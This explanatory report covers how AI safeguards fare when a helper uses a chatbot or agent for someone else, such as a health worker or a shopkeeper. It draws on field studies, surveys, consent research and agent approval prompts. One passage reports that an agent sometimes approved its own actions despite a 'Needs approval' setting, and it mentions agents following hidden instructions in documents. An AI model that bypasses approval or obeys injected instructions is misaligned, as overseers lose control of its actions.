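# AI safeguards when one person uses the system for another

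## Who is involved when one person uses an AI system for another

In intermediated use of an AI system, one person enters the request, interprets the answer, or does both for someone else. The person who operates the system is the helper, and the person they use it for, who is affected by the result, is the beneficiary. Many people in South Asia and Africa reach digital services this way, through a relative, a shopkeeper or a health worker. This matters for AI safety because most safeguards, the measures for preventing harm from an AI system, address whoever is looking at the screen.

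During a home visit in the Indian state of Rajasthan in 2024, an anaemic pregnant woman asked a community health worker what she should eat. Community health workers are local people with brief medical training who visit households; in India they are often called ASHAs. The health worker put the question to a WhatsApp chatbot, which suggested lentils, rice, egg and fish, and she passed this on. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) reports the visit as part of a field trial. The health worker was the helper and the pregnant woman was the beneficiary. Khushi Baby, a non-governmental organisation, provided the phone. It and Microsoft Research were the deployers, meaning the organisations that offer the AI system to people. OpenAI developed GPT-4, the language model behind the chatbot. If the health worker had typed the same question into a general-purpose chatbot, the wording might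 not have shown whether she was the one who was pregnant.

Researchers have recorded few cases of one person using an AI system for another. According to *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), work on AI for community health workers has looked mainly at accuracy, explainability and information retrieval. Most of what researchers know about helpers comes from studies of phones, so applying it to language models is an inference.

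### What helpers do

The terms for the helper's work come from *Intermediated technology use in developing communities* (Sambasivan, Cutrell and colleagues, 2010), an ethnography of two Bangalore slums. *Production of Use* (Sambasivan, 2012) gives the full account. Sambasivan spent 110 hours with 22 women, 20 of whom worked as domestic help or cooks. None had schooling beyond high school. She interviewed them, sat with them in their homes and beside the water pumps, and asked five people to photograph a day of their lives. She found three forms of help.

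In "proximate enabling", the helper enters the request. For example, Sushila, 45, who had never been to school, had her employer find her daughter's number in the phone and dial it, then talked to her daughter herself.

In "proximate translation", the beneficiary can partly operate the device, and the helper interprets its output. For example, Mythili, 30, opened a text message on her phone, could not understand it, and shouted for her 12-year-old daughter, who was learning English at school. Her daughter explained that it was a warning from the phone company that she had five rupees of credit left.

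In "surrogate usage", the helper uses the device on the beneficiary's behalf, and the beneficiary does not need to touch it. For example, Sharanya, who worked for a local organisation, looked up reproductive health problems on medical websites, printed the pages and read them aloud to women.

With a chatbot, the same three forms would be typing someone's question for them, reading out or translating the answer, and handling the whole exchange on their behalf. The Rajasthan visit is surrogate usage, except that the health worker had the chatbot with her in the woman's home. Sambasivan pictured the surrogate working at a distance, on a machine the beneficiary could not reach. In principle, a deployer could have the health worker's phone play audio for the woman.

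Illiteracy was only one reason the women in Bangalore needed help. Sambasivan also lists fear of the technology, habits of dependence, and cost, since families living on about 5,000 rupees a month spent roughly 4,500 of it on food, rent, schooling and other basics. Eight of the 22 women owned a phone, compared with 18 of their husbands. Shobana, 42, used a neighbour's phone because her husband took the household's only one to work. A chatbot that speaks would help someone who cannot read, but it would not give Shobana easier access to a phone.

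In every form of help, the helper relays what the system or the beneficiary said, which can mean passing it on, shortening it, translating it or leaving it out. In Bangalore, the accuracy of information depended on how well the helper had understood it, and less was lost in printouts than in phone calls or word of mouth. Shankar, 25, fixed his neighbours' television reception without explaining what he did, because an explanation "might have confused them". Information can also be lost between the beneficiary and the system. Shankaramma, 65, let her grandson or daughter dial for her but would not ask a neighbour, who might overhear and spread rumours. A woman with the same worry could leave a symptom out of a question she puts to a chatbot through a helper, or never ask it.

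This was a small study in one city of people whom the researcher reached through a local organisation and their own acquaintances, and the devices were mobile phones, televisions and video players. It shows that the three forms exist but gives little evidence of how common each is. A helper's mistakes are also harder to detect with AI. When Sushila's employer dialled the wrong number, a stranger would answer and Sushila would know at once, but a beneficiary has no comparable check if a helper garbles a chatbot's answer about a medicine.

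### Whose interests the helper serves

Either the helper or the person being helped may decide what to ask. Parikh and Ghosh (2006), in *Understanding and designing for intermediated information tasks in India*, called the person without access a "secondary user", who has to go through a proxy with the necessary access rights and skills. The proxy's filtering limits what the secondary user can look for, and the two may also be unequal in power. As a result, Parikh and Ghosh argued, secondary users might never know the full range of actions and knowledge open to them. This is probably a bigger problem with chatbots than with the systems of 2006. Someone who has never seen a chatbot does not know that it takes follow-up questions, or that its answer ended with advice to see a doctor, so they cannot ask the helper to follow up or to pass on the advice.

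The women in Bangalore look less helpless than this. Gauri, 52, went to her eight-year-old grandson for help with her phone and to a neighbour with more schooling for help with the video player. Janaki, 35, minded her neighbours' children in return for their help. Sambasivan objected to the picture of the beneficiary as a passive recipient, and she attributes the contrast partly to the setting. As she describes it, Parikh's research dealt with institutional and commercial intermediaries, while hers dealt with help among people who already knew each other. A person with several possible helpers can stop going to a bad one, which is not an option when the village has only one agent.

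A daughter who reads a message to her mother mostly wants what her mother wants, but other helpers make a living from the transaction. Schiff's *Intermediated Use of Digital Finance* describes agents who send and receive money for customers over the counter. The agents choose the provider, so they can always pick the one that pays the highest commission, and customers also face a risk of fraud. Caribou's *Identities Project Episode 4* describes a street seller of paan (betel leaf) in India who also arranged income-tax numbers. The seller was one of many intermediaries there, some of them volunteers and some working for a fee. Such intermediaries can remain when a service moves online. *Ghost in the Machine* reports that human agents still influence which workers get jobs on India's platforms for domestic work.

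Some people control the person they use the system for. *SoK* (Warford, Matthews and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on people at heightened digital risk, describes abusive partners who have physical access to a victim's devices and accounts. If such a partner types the question, a chatbot that replies with a helpline number gives it to the abuser instead of the victim.

Many helpers don't fit neatly into any of these descriptions. India's government pays ASHAs partly by the task, so a health worker who cares about a patient could still have a financial stake in what the patient decides. Warford and colleagues point out that even well-meaning carers reduce the privacy of the people they look after. A deployer needs to find out what the helper gains from each possible answer, and whether the beneficiary could go to somebody else for help.

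### Shared use is a different thing

In shared use, several people use one device or account, each acting for themselves. Two brothers who take turns asking a chatbot about their own homework are sharing it, and neither is a helper. Mythili, by contrast, had the phone to herself, and her daughter read the message for her. Schiff and Hutchful make the same distinction for digital finance in *What Are the Roles of Intermediated and Shared Use?*, separating a third party who completes a client's transaction from people who reach the service through a common phone or account.

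The distinction matters because the hazards differ. Sharing exposes one person's messages to another, and a chatbot that remembers past conversations may mix the two people up. Separate profiles would partly solve these problems, but they would not prevent a helper from leaving out part of the answer when passing it on.

Shared use also complicates the idea of a device owner. *Evaluating Shared Access* (Burrell, 2010), a study of mobile phones in rural Uganda, distinguishes between a phone's purchaser, owner, possessor, operator and user. One person may fill all five roles, or each may fall to a different person. In a talk the same year, *The Moral Economy of the Mobile Phone in Rural Uganda*, Burrell defined sharing as giving access to a privately owned good without direct payment. Social obligation steered phones towards people in need, such as the sick, but the same arrangements systematically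 excluded others, particularly women. *Gendered access to digital capital and mobile phone ownership among young people* (2022) later found a gap in ownership too. Among 11,030 people aged 15 to 24 in Rakai, a Ugandan district, men were more likely than women to have a phone.

The roles Burrell describes apply quite directly to AI, though she did not study it. Suppose a husband buys and owns the phone, his wife keeps it during the day, and their son uses it to ask a chatbot about his grandmother's pills. Whichever of them is holding the phone will see a consent prompt or login code, and the grandmother might not have chosen that person.

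Shared and intermediated use often occur together because they have the same causes. A person who cannot afford a phone borrows one, and the lender is usually the person who knows how to use it. Jan Chipchase's *What happens when people share an object*, on a Nokia field study in Uganda in July 2006, lists six practices of phone sharing, including "mediated communication", a way to get around illiteracy. *KrishiPustak* describes a social network that uses sound and pictures, for farmers in rural India who read little. Over four months, 306 farmers registered through the phones of eight agricultural mediators, about 38 farmers per phone.

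### The single-user assumption

A person who uses an AI system meets its safeguards in roughly this order. A consent prompt is a request for permission to collect data or to let the system take an action, such as making a payment. Account protections, such as passwords and login codes, keep other people out. If a request looks dangerous, the model may refuse, either by giving no answer or by only referring the person elsewhere, such as to a doctor. The answers it does give come with warnings that they may be wrong or that following them carries particular risks. Human oversight lets someone check what the system produces and stop or correct it.

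All of these safeguards can work as designed and still fail to protect the beneficiary, because they rely on the single-user assumption that one literate person owns the device, reads the screen, decides and is affected. When a helper is involved, any of these five claims can be false.

1. The operator can read. Written prompts and warnings depend on this. The helper often can read, which is why people ask for help, but Mythili's helper was 12, and a child who can read out a sentence about drug interactions may not be able to explain it. The beneficiary gets only what the helper passes on.

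2. The operator owns the device. Account protections depend on this. When a helper uses his own phone, the beneficiary's question stays in his chat history, behind his password. The lock keeps strangers away from both of them and does not protect the beneficiary from him.

3. The operator is the person consenting. In the Rajasthan trial the opt-in message went to the health workers' phones, and a health worker's "Yes" covered her own use of the chatbot. It is much less clear that it covered a patient's anaemia.

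4. The operator is the person at risk. Refusals and warnings both involve a guess about who might get hurt. Bad advice about diet in pregnancy might embarrass the health worker. It could injure the woman she visits.

5. The operator can complain. The button for reporting a bad answer sits in the chat window. A beneficiary may not know that the answer came from an AI system, let alone whose, and if her complaint is about the helper, the only route to the deployer may run through him.

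Checking these separately is useful because fixing one can leave the others unchanged. For example, spoken answers help a beneficiary who cannot read, but they don't give her a way to complain.

Security researchers had identified part of the problem before chatbots became common. Warford and colleagues reviewed 85 papers, most of them from security and human-computer interaction conferences between 2016 and 2020, and listed "one person per device or account" among the technology assumptions that fail for people at risk. People who depend on others for care share their account details to get things done, women in South Asia share phones with their families by custom, and abusers force people to give them access. The reviewers add that support for child and family accounts has improved since many of the papers came out. Their finding is good evidence against assuming that the operator owns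 the device, and it is relevant to consent. It does not address who is harmed by a wrong answer, a question that hardly arose for the technologies they covered.

The papers also focus heavily on Western countries, especially the United States. This limits their use to anyone interested in Rajasthan or Uganda, but it shows that the assumption fails in rich countries as well. Refugees in the United States gave caseworkers their passwords to get social services or apply for jobs. Older people with failing memories gave theirs to their carers. Some people with impaired sight sent photographs to strangers on crowdsourcing services to have objects identified, and worried that a credit card might be in the picture.

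Designers are now considering language models for this kind of work. *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026) contains a fictional comic strip about Alex, a peer specialist (a mental-health supporter who has been through similar troubles), and Sam, who uses the service. While they talk, Alex uses a chatbot to gather information and check which benefit programmes Sam qualifies for. Alex has the same role as the health worker, and Sam the same role as the pregnant woman. If the chatbot gets the eligibility rules wrong, Sam could miss out on benefits.

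## Finding out how many people are reached through a helper

Deployers usually count users by account or phone number. Alex, the peer specialist, therefore counts as one user whether asking for nobody else or for forty people, and Sam is not counted. The social network for Indian farmers avoided this problem because each farmer registered separately. It would have recorded eight users instead of 306 if it had used one account for each mediator's phone.

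The account may name the wrong operator. Feminism in India's *Don't Post That* profiles Meena Kashyap, a 55-year-old in the city of Gwalior who has her own smartphone but uses a SIM card in her son's name. In low- and middle-income economies, 23% of mobile phone owners have a SIM in someone else's name, according to LHoFT's *Global Findex Database 2025*, a summary of the World Bank's survey of financial and digital access.

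### What conversation studies record

Studies of chatbot conversations do not yet measure how many people are reached through a helper. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) analysed 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, but did not record whether people were asking for themselves or for someone else. They sorted conversations by topic, by purpose (work, coursework or personal) and by whether the person wanted information, wanted a task done or was expressing feelings. A woman asking about her own tablets and a daughter asking about her mother's would both count as personal use on a health topic. Most of the categories came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on how people use their chatbots.

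Health and wellness was the largest topic in India, at 8.0% of conversations, and translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan, at 7.2%. Either topic could include many conversations on someone else's behalf or very few. One of the researchers read 100 expressive conversations from each country in full, noting what people disclosed and what they asked for, but the study gives no count of questions asked for others.

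The participants were also an unusual group. The researchers recruited them through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks, and each person confirmed that the account was their own. They may well be the people their relatives ask for help, but the study has no information from those relatives. It also leaves out anyone who reaches AI through WhatsApp. The researchers plan to give academics access to some of the conversations, with identifying details removed, so someone could still label whom each question was about.

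Text-message chatbots may reach more people who depend on a helper. Levine's *Millions of People Are Using LLMs Who Have Never Googled Anything* describes a planned study of AfriGPT, a chatbot that the mobile operator Africell offers by SMS in Sierra Leone, where fewer than half of adults own a phone. At first, the researchers will not be able to link messages to one another, so they will not know whether twenty questions came from one person or twenty, let alone who else was with the sender. Some customers buy a one-day subscription every few months and use it heavily that day. Levine attributes this to price, which is probably the main reason, but a person collecting neighbours' questions would produce the same pattern.

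### What the surveys measure

Surveys can reach people who have never had an account, but most cover phones rather than help. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, runs a yearly survey that covers borrowed phones. *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (GSMA, 2026) draws on more than 16,000 face-to-face interviews in 14 countries. *Pakistan's mobile internet gender gap falls to 8%* (Hussain, 2026) gives the 2026 figures for Pakistan. According to TelecomLead's *GSMA Report*, women online in India and Ethiopia also rely on other people's phones far more than men do. The latest percentages for India below, however, are from *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2025* (GSMA, 2025).

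Three Indian surveys address the question in different ways. NCAER, an economic research institute in Delhi, asked households about needing help (NCAER, 2026). BOOM's *The Internet Isn't Built For India's Teens* reports on a RATI Foundation survey that asked teenagers about their phones. YLAC and Youth Ki Awaaz's *How Young Indians Navigate Digital Life* (2026) covers a wider age range.

| Source | Who answered | Result |
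|---|---|---|
| Hussain, on GSMA's 2026 report | About 1,000 adults in Pakistan, September to November 2025 | 28% of women and 4% of men who use mobile internet own no internet-enabled phone |
| GSMA, 2025 report | About 2,000 adults in India, 2024 | 18% of women and 7% of men who use mobile internet do so only on a borrowed phone |
| GSMA, 2025 report | About 1,000 adults in Senegal, 2024 | 12% of women and 5% of men who use mobile internet own no internet-enabled phone |
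| NCAER | Indian households that use digital services | 20.4% need help from someone outside the household, and nearly a third of those with no education do |
| BOOM, on the RATI survey | 1,277 Indian teenagers | 62% use a shared phone |
| YLAC and Youth Ki Awaaz | 3,907 Indians aged 11 to 30 | 21.5% have no phone of their own and use a shared family device |

GSMA's *Methodology* (2025) bases the borrowing figures on the question "Have you ever used the internet on a mobile phone?" Interviewers also read out examples, such as Facebook and WhatsApp. Anyone who had used the internet on a mobile phone in the past three months counted as a user, whoever owned the phone. A woman whose daughter asks a chatbot for her would probably answer no and be left out of the borrowing figures, while a woman who borrows her husband's phone and types for herself is included even though she has no helper. The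 figures could therefore understate or overstate intermediated use.

They also cover only women who are already online. In Pakistan, 53% of women used mobile internet in 2025, so 28% of them is about 15% of all women. The equivalent for India in 2024 is about 7%. Many likely beneficiaries are outside these groups. Hussain reports that 32% of Pakistani women who knew about mobile internet but did not use it gave difficulty with reading and writing as their main reason.

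Small changes from year to year mean little. Pakistan's figure for women fell from 35% to 28%, but the fall could be chance, because the earlier figure came from only 267 women and has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. GSMA also revises its questions every year and warns against reading too much into changes within a country. It has used the After Access surveys, which Research ICT Africa and its partners run, to estimate gender gaps in internet use in Uganda and South Africa, but those estimates do not measure borrowing.

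Subtracting phone owners from internet users doesn't show how many people go online with a borrowed phone. India's latest National Family Health Survey found that 64.3% of women use the internet and 63.6% own a mobile phone, according to The News Minute's *Women’s internet use nearly doubles but access gaps remain*. The 0.7-point difference would equal the share of women who borrow only if every woman with a phone went online, and many don't.

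For *The Global Findex Database 2025* (2025), the World Bank asked some people whether they had used their own SIM card in another person's phone in the past three months, and 974 of 5,275 (18.5%) said yes. This percentage is not an estimate for any country, because the counts are unweighted and interviewers asked only people who had given a particular answer to an earlier question.

NCAER's figure comes closest to measuring use through a helper, because it measures help. It leaves out help from inside the household, such as Mythili had from her daughter. It also covers digital services in general, so applying it to chatbots is an inference. People might need less help with a chatbot that understands speech than with a government form, or the chatbot might attract people who had never tried to go online.

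The RATI survey covered well-off and poor urban teenagers and poor rural teenagers. Of those on shared phones, 62% had to ask permission each time they went online, which is 38% of the whole sample. The figure was 73% among poor rural girls on shared phones. Only 18% of all the teenagers said they had never shared a password, half had their own email address, and 15% had ever refused an app's request for permission. These figures are good evidence that the single-user assumption fails for many Indian teenagers, but a teenager who shares a phone is not necessarily a beneficiary.

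RATI's 62% is higher than the 21.5% in the YLAC survey partly because YLAC included people in their twenties, and partly because of how sharing was defined. YLAC's respondents chose between having their own phone, using a shared family device and rarely getting a phone at all, so a teenager who owns a phone and lends it to a brother would not count as sharing. An earlier YLAC programme, which worked with more than 10,000 students, found that over 77% had shared access. Figures for "shared phones" in India are therefore hard to interpret without the ages and definition used.

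### The claim that 67% of rural women borrow

A much higher figure is also in circulation, but it is almost certainly a mistake. Feminism in India reports that 67% of rural Indian women online use someone else's phone, citing a 2024 report by IAMAI, an internet industry association, and Kantar, a market research firm. That report has a slide on everyone who goes online using another person's mobile, a group that made up 20% of India's internet users. Of this group, 67% were rural and 59% were female. IAMAI's slide for the previous year has the same layout, with 63% rural and 77% female. Somebody seems to have misread the share of borrowers who are rural as the share of rural women online who borrow.

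A rough calculation supports this reading. Women were 58% of the rural borrowers, according to Entrepreneur India's *Internet Users in India Set to Cross 900 Mn*. Multiplying 20% by 67% and then by 58% gives about 8%, the share of all Indian internet users who are rural women using someone else's phone. If these women were 67% of rural women online, rural women would be only 12% of internet users, which seems too low given that women are 47% of users and a large part of the population is rural. Assuming rural women are a quarter of users, about 31% of them borrow.

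### How to estimate reach

A deployer cannot use any of these figures to work out how many people its own system reaches. It needs to run a survey, supported by its logs and a little observation.

The survey should start with a random sample of accounts. Sampling conversations instead would pick out busy helpers too often. Health workers, shopkeepers and others who help many people need a separate sample, because a few of them can account for most beneficiaries and a small general sample could miss them. Useful questions for account holders are:

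1. The last time you used the chatbot, were you asking for yourself or for someone else?
2. In the past 30 days, how many different people have you asked it something for, not counting yourself?
3. Did any of those people type, speak to the chatbot or read the answer on the screen themselves?
4. Does anyone else use this account to ask their own questions?

The fourth question separates shared use from intermediated use. Helpers may forget people, or exaggerate if they think the deployer wants them to be busy, so interviewers should also speak to people in the places the system serves, whether or not they have an account. They can ask, "In the past 30 days, has anyone looked something up for you on a phone?" and then show a picture of the chatbot or play its voice, since a beneficiary may not know what the helper used. Interviewers should also ask each person how many different people have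 done this for them and whether they have ever used the chatbot themselves. These interviews are best held where the helper can't hear.

Logs are cheaper, and they cover every conversation. Signs of a helper include phrases such as "my mother" or "the patient", ages and conditions that could not all belong to one person, and requests to make an answer simple enough to pass on. All of these signs can mislead, since people say "a friend" when they mean themselves. A helper may also type a beneficiary's exact words, so "I am pregnant" may come from a man's account. Two brothers who each use the same account for themselves would also produce a mixture of ages.

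There seem to be no published error rates for these signs, so a deployer has to measure its own. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did this for a different purpose, labelling 194 conversations by hand and comparing the labels with those of their automatic classifier. Only 35% of the conversations the classifier marked as expressive really were (its precision), and it found 78% of the conversations that were expressive (its recall). The corrected share is the flagged share multiplied by precision and divided by recall. If those rates held throughout, a flagged share of 20% would become about 9%.

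A search for signs of a helper may well undercount the conversations that involve one. For example, with invented figures, if a search flags 10% of conversations with a precision of 80% and a recall of 40%, the corrected share is 20%. Rereading the conversations is not enough to measure precision and recall, because a reader can't tell whose fever "I have a fever" refers to. The deployer has to ask a random sample of operators, right after a conversation, whom the question was for, and the sample has to include conversations that the search did not flag.

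A few half-days of observation will show whether the survey answers are believable. An observer in a clinic or shop, or on home visits, can note whose question it was, who held the device, who typed and who saw or heard the answer, then compare the tally with what the helper reports for the same day. Beneficiaries should have the chance to refuse. Observers need to spread their visits over several days, because people who depend on someone else's phone may not get it daily. Among women in Pakistan who were online, 48% of those without their own internet-enabled phone used mobile internet every day, compared with 94% of those who had one. Helpers may also behave differently when watched, so observation works better as a check on the survey than as a way to count the people reached.

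### A worked example

In this invented example, a chatbot has 1,000 accounts, each with one operator. A survey finds that 700 operators ask only for themselves and 300 are helpers, who each ask for themselves and for five others. The helpers therefore have 300 × 5 = 1,500 beneficiaries. The chatbot reaches 1,000 + 1,500 = 2,500 people, and 60% of them never operate it.

This answer assumes that each beneficiary has only one helper and no account of their own, and that each account has only one operator.

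| Situation | People reached | Never operate it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 2,500 | 1,500 | 60% |
| Every beneficiary has two of the helpers | 1,750 | 750 | 43% |
| 300 beneficiaries also have their own accounts | 2,200 | 1,200 | 55% |
| 100 accounts each have a second operator, who asks only for themselves | 2,600 | 1,500 | 58% |

In practice, some beneficiaries will use one helper and others three. A deployer can account for this by sampling people from the helpers' lists and asking how many helpers each one uses. Someone with two helpers is on two lists and counts as half a person on each, and someone with three counts as a third on each. Adding up the fractions gives the number of different people.

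The size of the survey also affects the precision of the estimate. If the 30% figure for accounts belonging to helpers came from a random sample of 100 accounts, the true proportion could easily be anywhere from 21% to 39%. If each helper has five beneficiaries and no beneficiary is counted twice, the system would then reach between 2,050 and 2,950 people.

Counting questions instead of people can make beneficiaries look like a minor concern. Suppose each of the 1,000 operators asks ten questions a month for themselves, and the 300 helpers among them also ask one question for each of five other people. Then 1,500 of the 11,500 questions, or 13%, are for someone else, although beneficiaries are 60% of the people the answers affect.

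## Checking consent when a helper presses the button

A consent prompt is usually the first safeguard a person sees. The app requests access to the microphone or contacts list, whoever is holding the phone taps "Allow", and the deployer records that the user agreed. When a helper is holding the phone, that record doesn't show whether the beneficiary agreed or even knew about the request.

Valid consent must come from the person whose data it is. That person must have the capacity to understand and weigh the choice, have the information they need, and decide voluntarily, with a real option to refuse. A health worker in the Rajasthan trial could have met all three conditions when she answered the opt-in message, even if her patient never heard the question.

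Beneficiaries rarely lack the capacity to consent. An adult who cannot read can still decide whether a company may keep a record of her illness, once someone tells her that the company wants to. Guardians decide for young children and for some adults with severe cognitive impairments, but being able to read the screen does not make a helper a guardian. Sometimes the helper lacks the capacity to consent. Mythili's daughter, who explained her mother's text messages, was 12, and India's data protection law requires a parent's or guardian's consent for anyone under 18.

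A more common problem is that the beneficiary lacks information. She needs to know what the deployer will collect, who will see it, what they will use it for and how she can stop it. The prompt may explain all of this clearly to the helper, but if he only asks her, "It wants permission, shall I press yes?", she learns none of it.

Whether a patient decides voluntarily depends on the helper as well as the deployer. She might be willing to refuse a company her data but reluctant to seem difficult to the health worker who visits her home. The health worker may also be under pressure if her supervisor counts how many patients she registers.

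### Who answers permission requests in urban India

*I Just Press Allow*, a 2026 study by Popuri, Sanghi and colleagues, describes how people new to smartphones deal with permission requests. The researchers interviewed 50 people in and around Indian cities, 26 women and 24 men, aged 19 to 58, whose education ranged from no schooling to postgraduate degrees. They recruited participants through community centres, phone shops, educational institutions and word of mouth, and then through people they had already met. Participants had to own a smartphone and use it regularly without knowing what it did in the background.

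Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and was in Hindi, Telugu or English. The researchers avoided technical terms. For example, they asked what people did when the phone requested access to their camera or location. They also asked who had installed the apps and who helped with settings. They asked for participants' consent aloud, using a script in local languages and simple pictures, because many participants would have struggled with a form.

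The researchers repeatedly found what they call "resigned consent", in which people comply because they see no workable alternative. A 31-year-old construction worker tried to book a cab through an app that asked for access to her location, contacts and microphone. When she refused, the app would not open. After several attempts she allowed everything, and she has pressed "Allow" for every app since. "I feel like I'm not really choosing," she told them. She could operate the phone and had no helper, so the only problem with her consent was that it wasn't voluntary.

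Others, especially older and less confident participants, handed the decision to someone else. A 36-year-old domestic worker had a phone from her son, who had installed everything on it. When an app requested access to her contacts, she handed him the phone and he dealt with it. She told the researchers that she trusted him but wasn't sure what he had pressed. He may have pressed "Deny", but either way the app treated his choice as hers. The people whose numbers were in her contacts had no say.

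A 34-year-old tailor wanted a loan app, so she went to a shopkeeper, who took her phone and quickly set the app up. She noticed messages asking for access to her camera and her texts, which often contain bank balances and login codes, but he told her this was normal and she didn't ask again. She knew more about the request than the domestic worker did, but her helper had less reason to look after her. The study doesn't establish whether he earned anything from the installation or what the lender did with her texts.

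A relative's advice sometimes stops people from learning about their own phones. A 50-year-old woman asked her grandson about a lock symbol. He told her not to touch it because it was for safety, and she never opened it. Once a relative had chosen the settings, participants rarely looked at them again.

This is good evidence that such delegation happens, but not of how common it is. The participants were a convenience sample, and the researchers don't report how many handed over their decisions. They heard only from the phone's owner, not from the son or the shopkeeper, and did not watch anyone respond to a prompt. They also recruited phone owners, which left out people who rely entirely on someone else's device.

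The study covered phone apps, so applying it to chatbots is an inference. Chatbots may well make the problem worse. A phone app's request for contacts at least specifies the data, whereas a chatbot often asks for consent once, at the start, and the helper then types in whatever comes up. A health worker who agrees in January could be entering details in June about a patient's pregnancy that had not begun when the worker agreed.

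### One tap can stand for three decisions

When a helper taps "Allow", the system may treat it as settling three separate matters.

| Decision | Who can make it | Example | What it doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to use the helper's data | The helper | A health worker lets the deployer keep her phone number and messages | Whether the deployer may keep facts about her patients |
| Consent to use the beneficiary's data | The beneficiary | A patient lets the deployer keep a record of her anaemia | Whether the health worker may book or buy anything for her |
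| Authority for the helper to act | The beneficiary | A patient asks the health worker to book a blood test | Whether the deployer may use her data for anything else |

A person can make any one of these decisions without the others. A woman who tells her daughter "ask the phone about my tablets" has authorised her to ask. We can reasonably infer that the system may use the name of the tablets to answer, but it is much harder to infer that the deployer may keep the conversation for a year or train a model on it.

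Keeping the decisions separate also makes it easier to see how to fix a mistake. If the beneficiary never agreed to have her data stored, the deployer can stop storing it and still answer the question. But if the helper applied for a loan in her name without her authorisation, deleting her data won't cancel the loan.

### When an AI agent asks for approval

Authority matters more with AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks such as filling in forms or buying things. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced AI assistant as one that acts on behalf of a user, in line with the user's expectations. If a shopkeeper asks an agent to apply for a woman's pension, he is the user, so the agent could meet his expectations and still do something she never wanted.

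Developers make agents pause for approval before risky steps. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that ChatGPT operates on a remote computer. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* cover agents that work in the person's own browser.

| Agent | When it asks | Payments | How approval can become less frequent |
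|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Before visiting a new website, and before actions that are hard to reverse or create a financial or legal commitment | Asks for confirmation in the chat | The user can allow websites in advance, but important actions still need confirmation |
| Claude in Chrome | Before each action in manual mode, and before entering potentially sensitive information in any mode | Prohibited | "Automatically approve", the default in one version of the side panel, has Claude check most actions itself |
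| Gemini in Chrome | Before starting a task, sending messages, submitting forms or scheduling events | May hand the final step to the user | The user can give lasting permission to sign in to a site |

The approval card for an app connected to ChatGPT describes the app and the proposed action. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, the choices can include "Deny", "Allow once" and, for some personal accounts, "Always allow". OpenAI says that sharing someone's health or identity information may need extra review. A good card could show the shopkeeper exactly what he is about to send, but he would still be the one approving it, not the person he is helping.

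None of these help pages mentions a step for finding out whose money, data or name is involved. Google's page makes the user responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases. In the pension example, the user would be the shopkeeper, but the woman could lose her pension if there is a mistake in the application.

Researchers have designed these prompts mostly to protect users from agents. They have paid much less attention to protecting other people from users, so a prompt that works well against an agent's mistakes may do nothing to stop a dishonest shopkeeper. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions. Where a system specified a threat, it was usually an agent that hallucinates or follows instructions hidden in a web page or document. Only one system's specified threats included malicious users, in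 a setting with several users.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With a permission set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, so a helper would have had no prompt to relay. They found no way to approve or deny actions in ChatGPT's agent mode. According to OpenAI, that mode is no longer available, and the cloud browser that now handles such tasks prompts for approval.

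Even people acting for themselves often don't read the prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) questioned 16 users of AI agents, recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn. Only three read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. The wording may be partly to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that approval prompts tend to show the command an agent is about to run rather than its effect on the user's files. The 16 users were technically confident and were protecting their own work. A helper with a queue of customers might read even less, though one who is nervous about a neighbour's money might read more.

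For now, a village helper is more likely to have a chatbot than one of these agents. OpenAI does not include its cloud browser in its free plan or its cheaper Go plan, and Claude in Chrome also requires a paid plan. Google offers auto browse to paying subscribers in India and the United States.

Indian payment companies could bring agents to many more people. UPI, India's instant payment system, normally requires a PIN for a purchase. Razorpay, a payments company, has tested purchases inside ChatGPT in which the customer authorises the AI agent once, within spending limits, instead of approving each purchase. The test relies on two existing features. UPI Circle lets an account holder share access with another person, who can then pay from the account (Payment Expert, 2026), and Reserve Pay sets money aside for later payments. Many banks limit the reserve to 10,000 rupees and 90 days, according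 to PaymentsJournal.

UPI Circle is useful here because it makes granting authority a separate decision. A mother can let her son pay from her account without giving him her PIN. But the protection depends on who sets it up. If the son does it on her phone while she waits, a single tap that no one explained to her could authorize three months of purchases.

### What approval by proxy looks like with mobile money

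Mobile-money customers in Africa have been approving payments through other people for years. They keep a balance on a phone account, and mobile-money agents, usually small shopkeepers, take deposits and pay out cash. The customer's secret PIN serves the same purpose as an AI agent's confirmation prompt.

CGAP's *Digital Finance and Illiteracy*, an older account based on more than 30 interviews in Uganda, describes how customers who could not read registered for mobile money and withdrew cash. The agent asked them questions aloud and filled in a form in English. The customers then put an inked thumbprint under terms they could not read. They chose a four-digit PIN, but the agent entered it and sometimes wrote it on paper for them to keep. When they wanted cash, they handed over the phone and the agent entered the PIN again. He took the official fee and an extra 1,000 shillings, about 27 US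 cents, as an "office fee". The customers knew the extra fee wasn't official but felt unable to do anything about it.

The provider's system recorded every one of these withdrawals as approved by the customer. The arrangement also made it harder for a customer to switch agents, because she would have to tell a second person her PIN.

Unofficial charges are fairly common. Innovations for Poverty Action interviewed customers outside agents' premises and sent people to make real transactions. It found extra charges on 19% of withdrawals in Tanzania and 18% in Bangladesh. These figures include customers who enter their own PIN, so they don't show how much of the overcharging comes from someone else approving the transaction.

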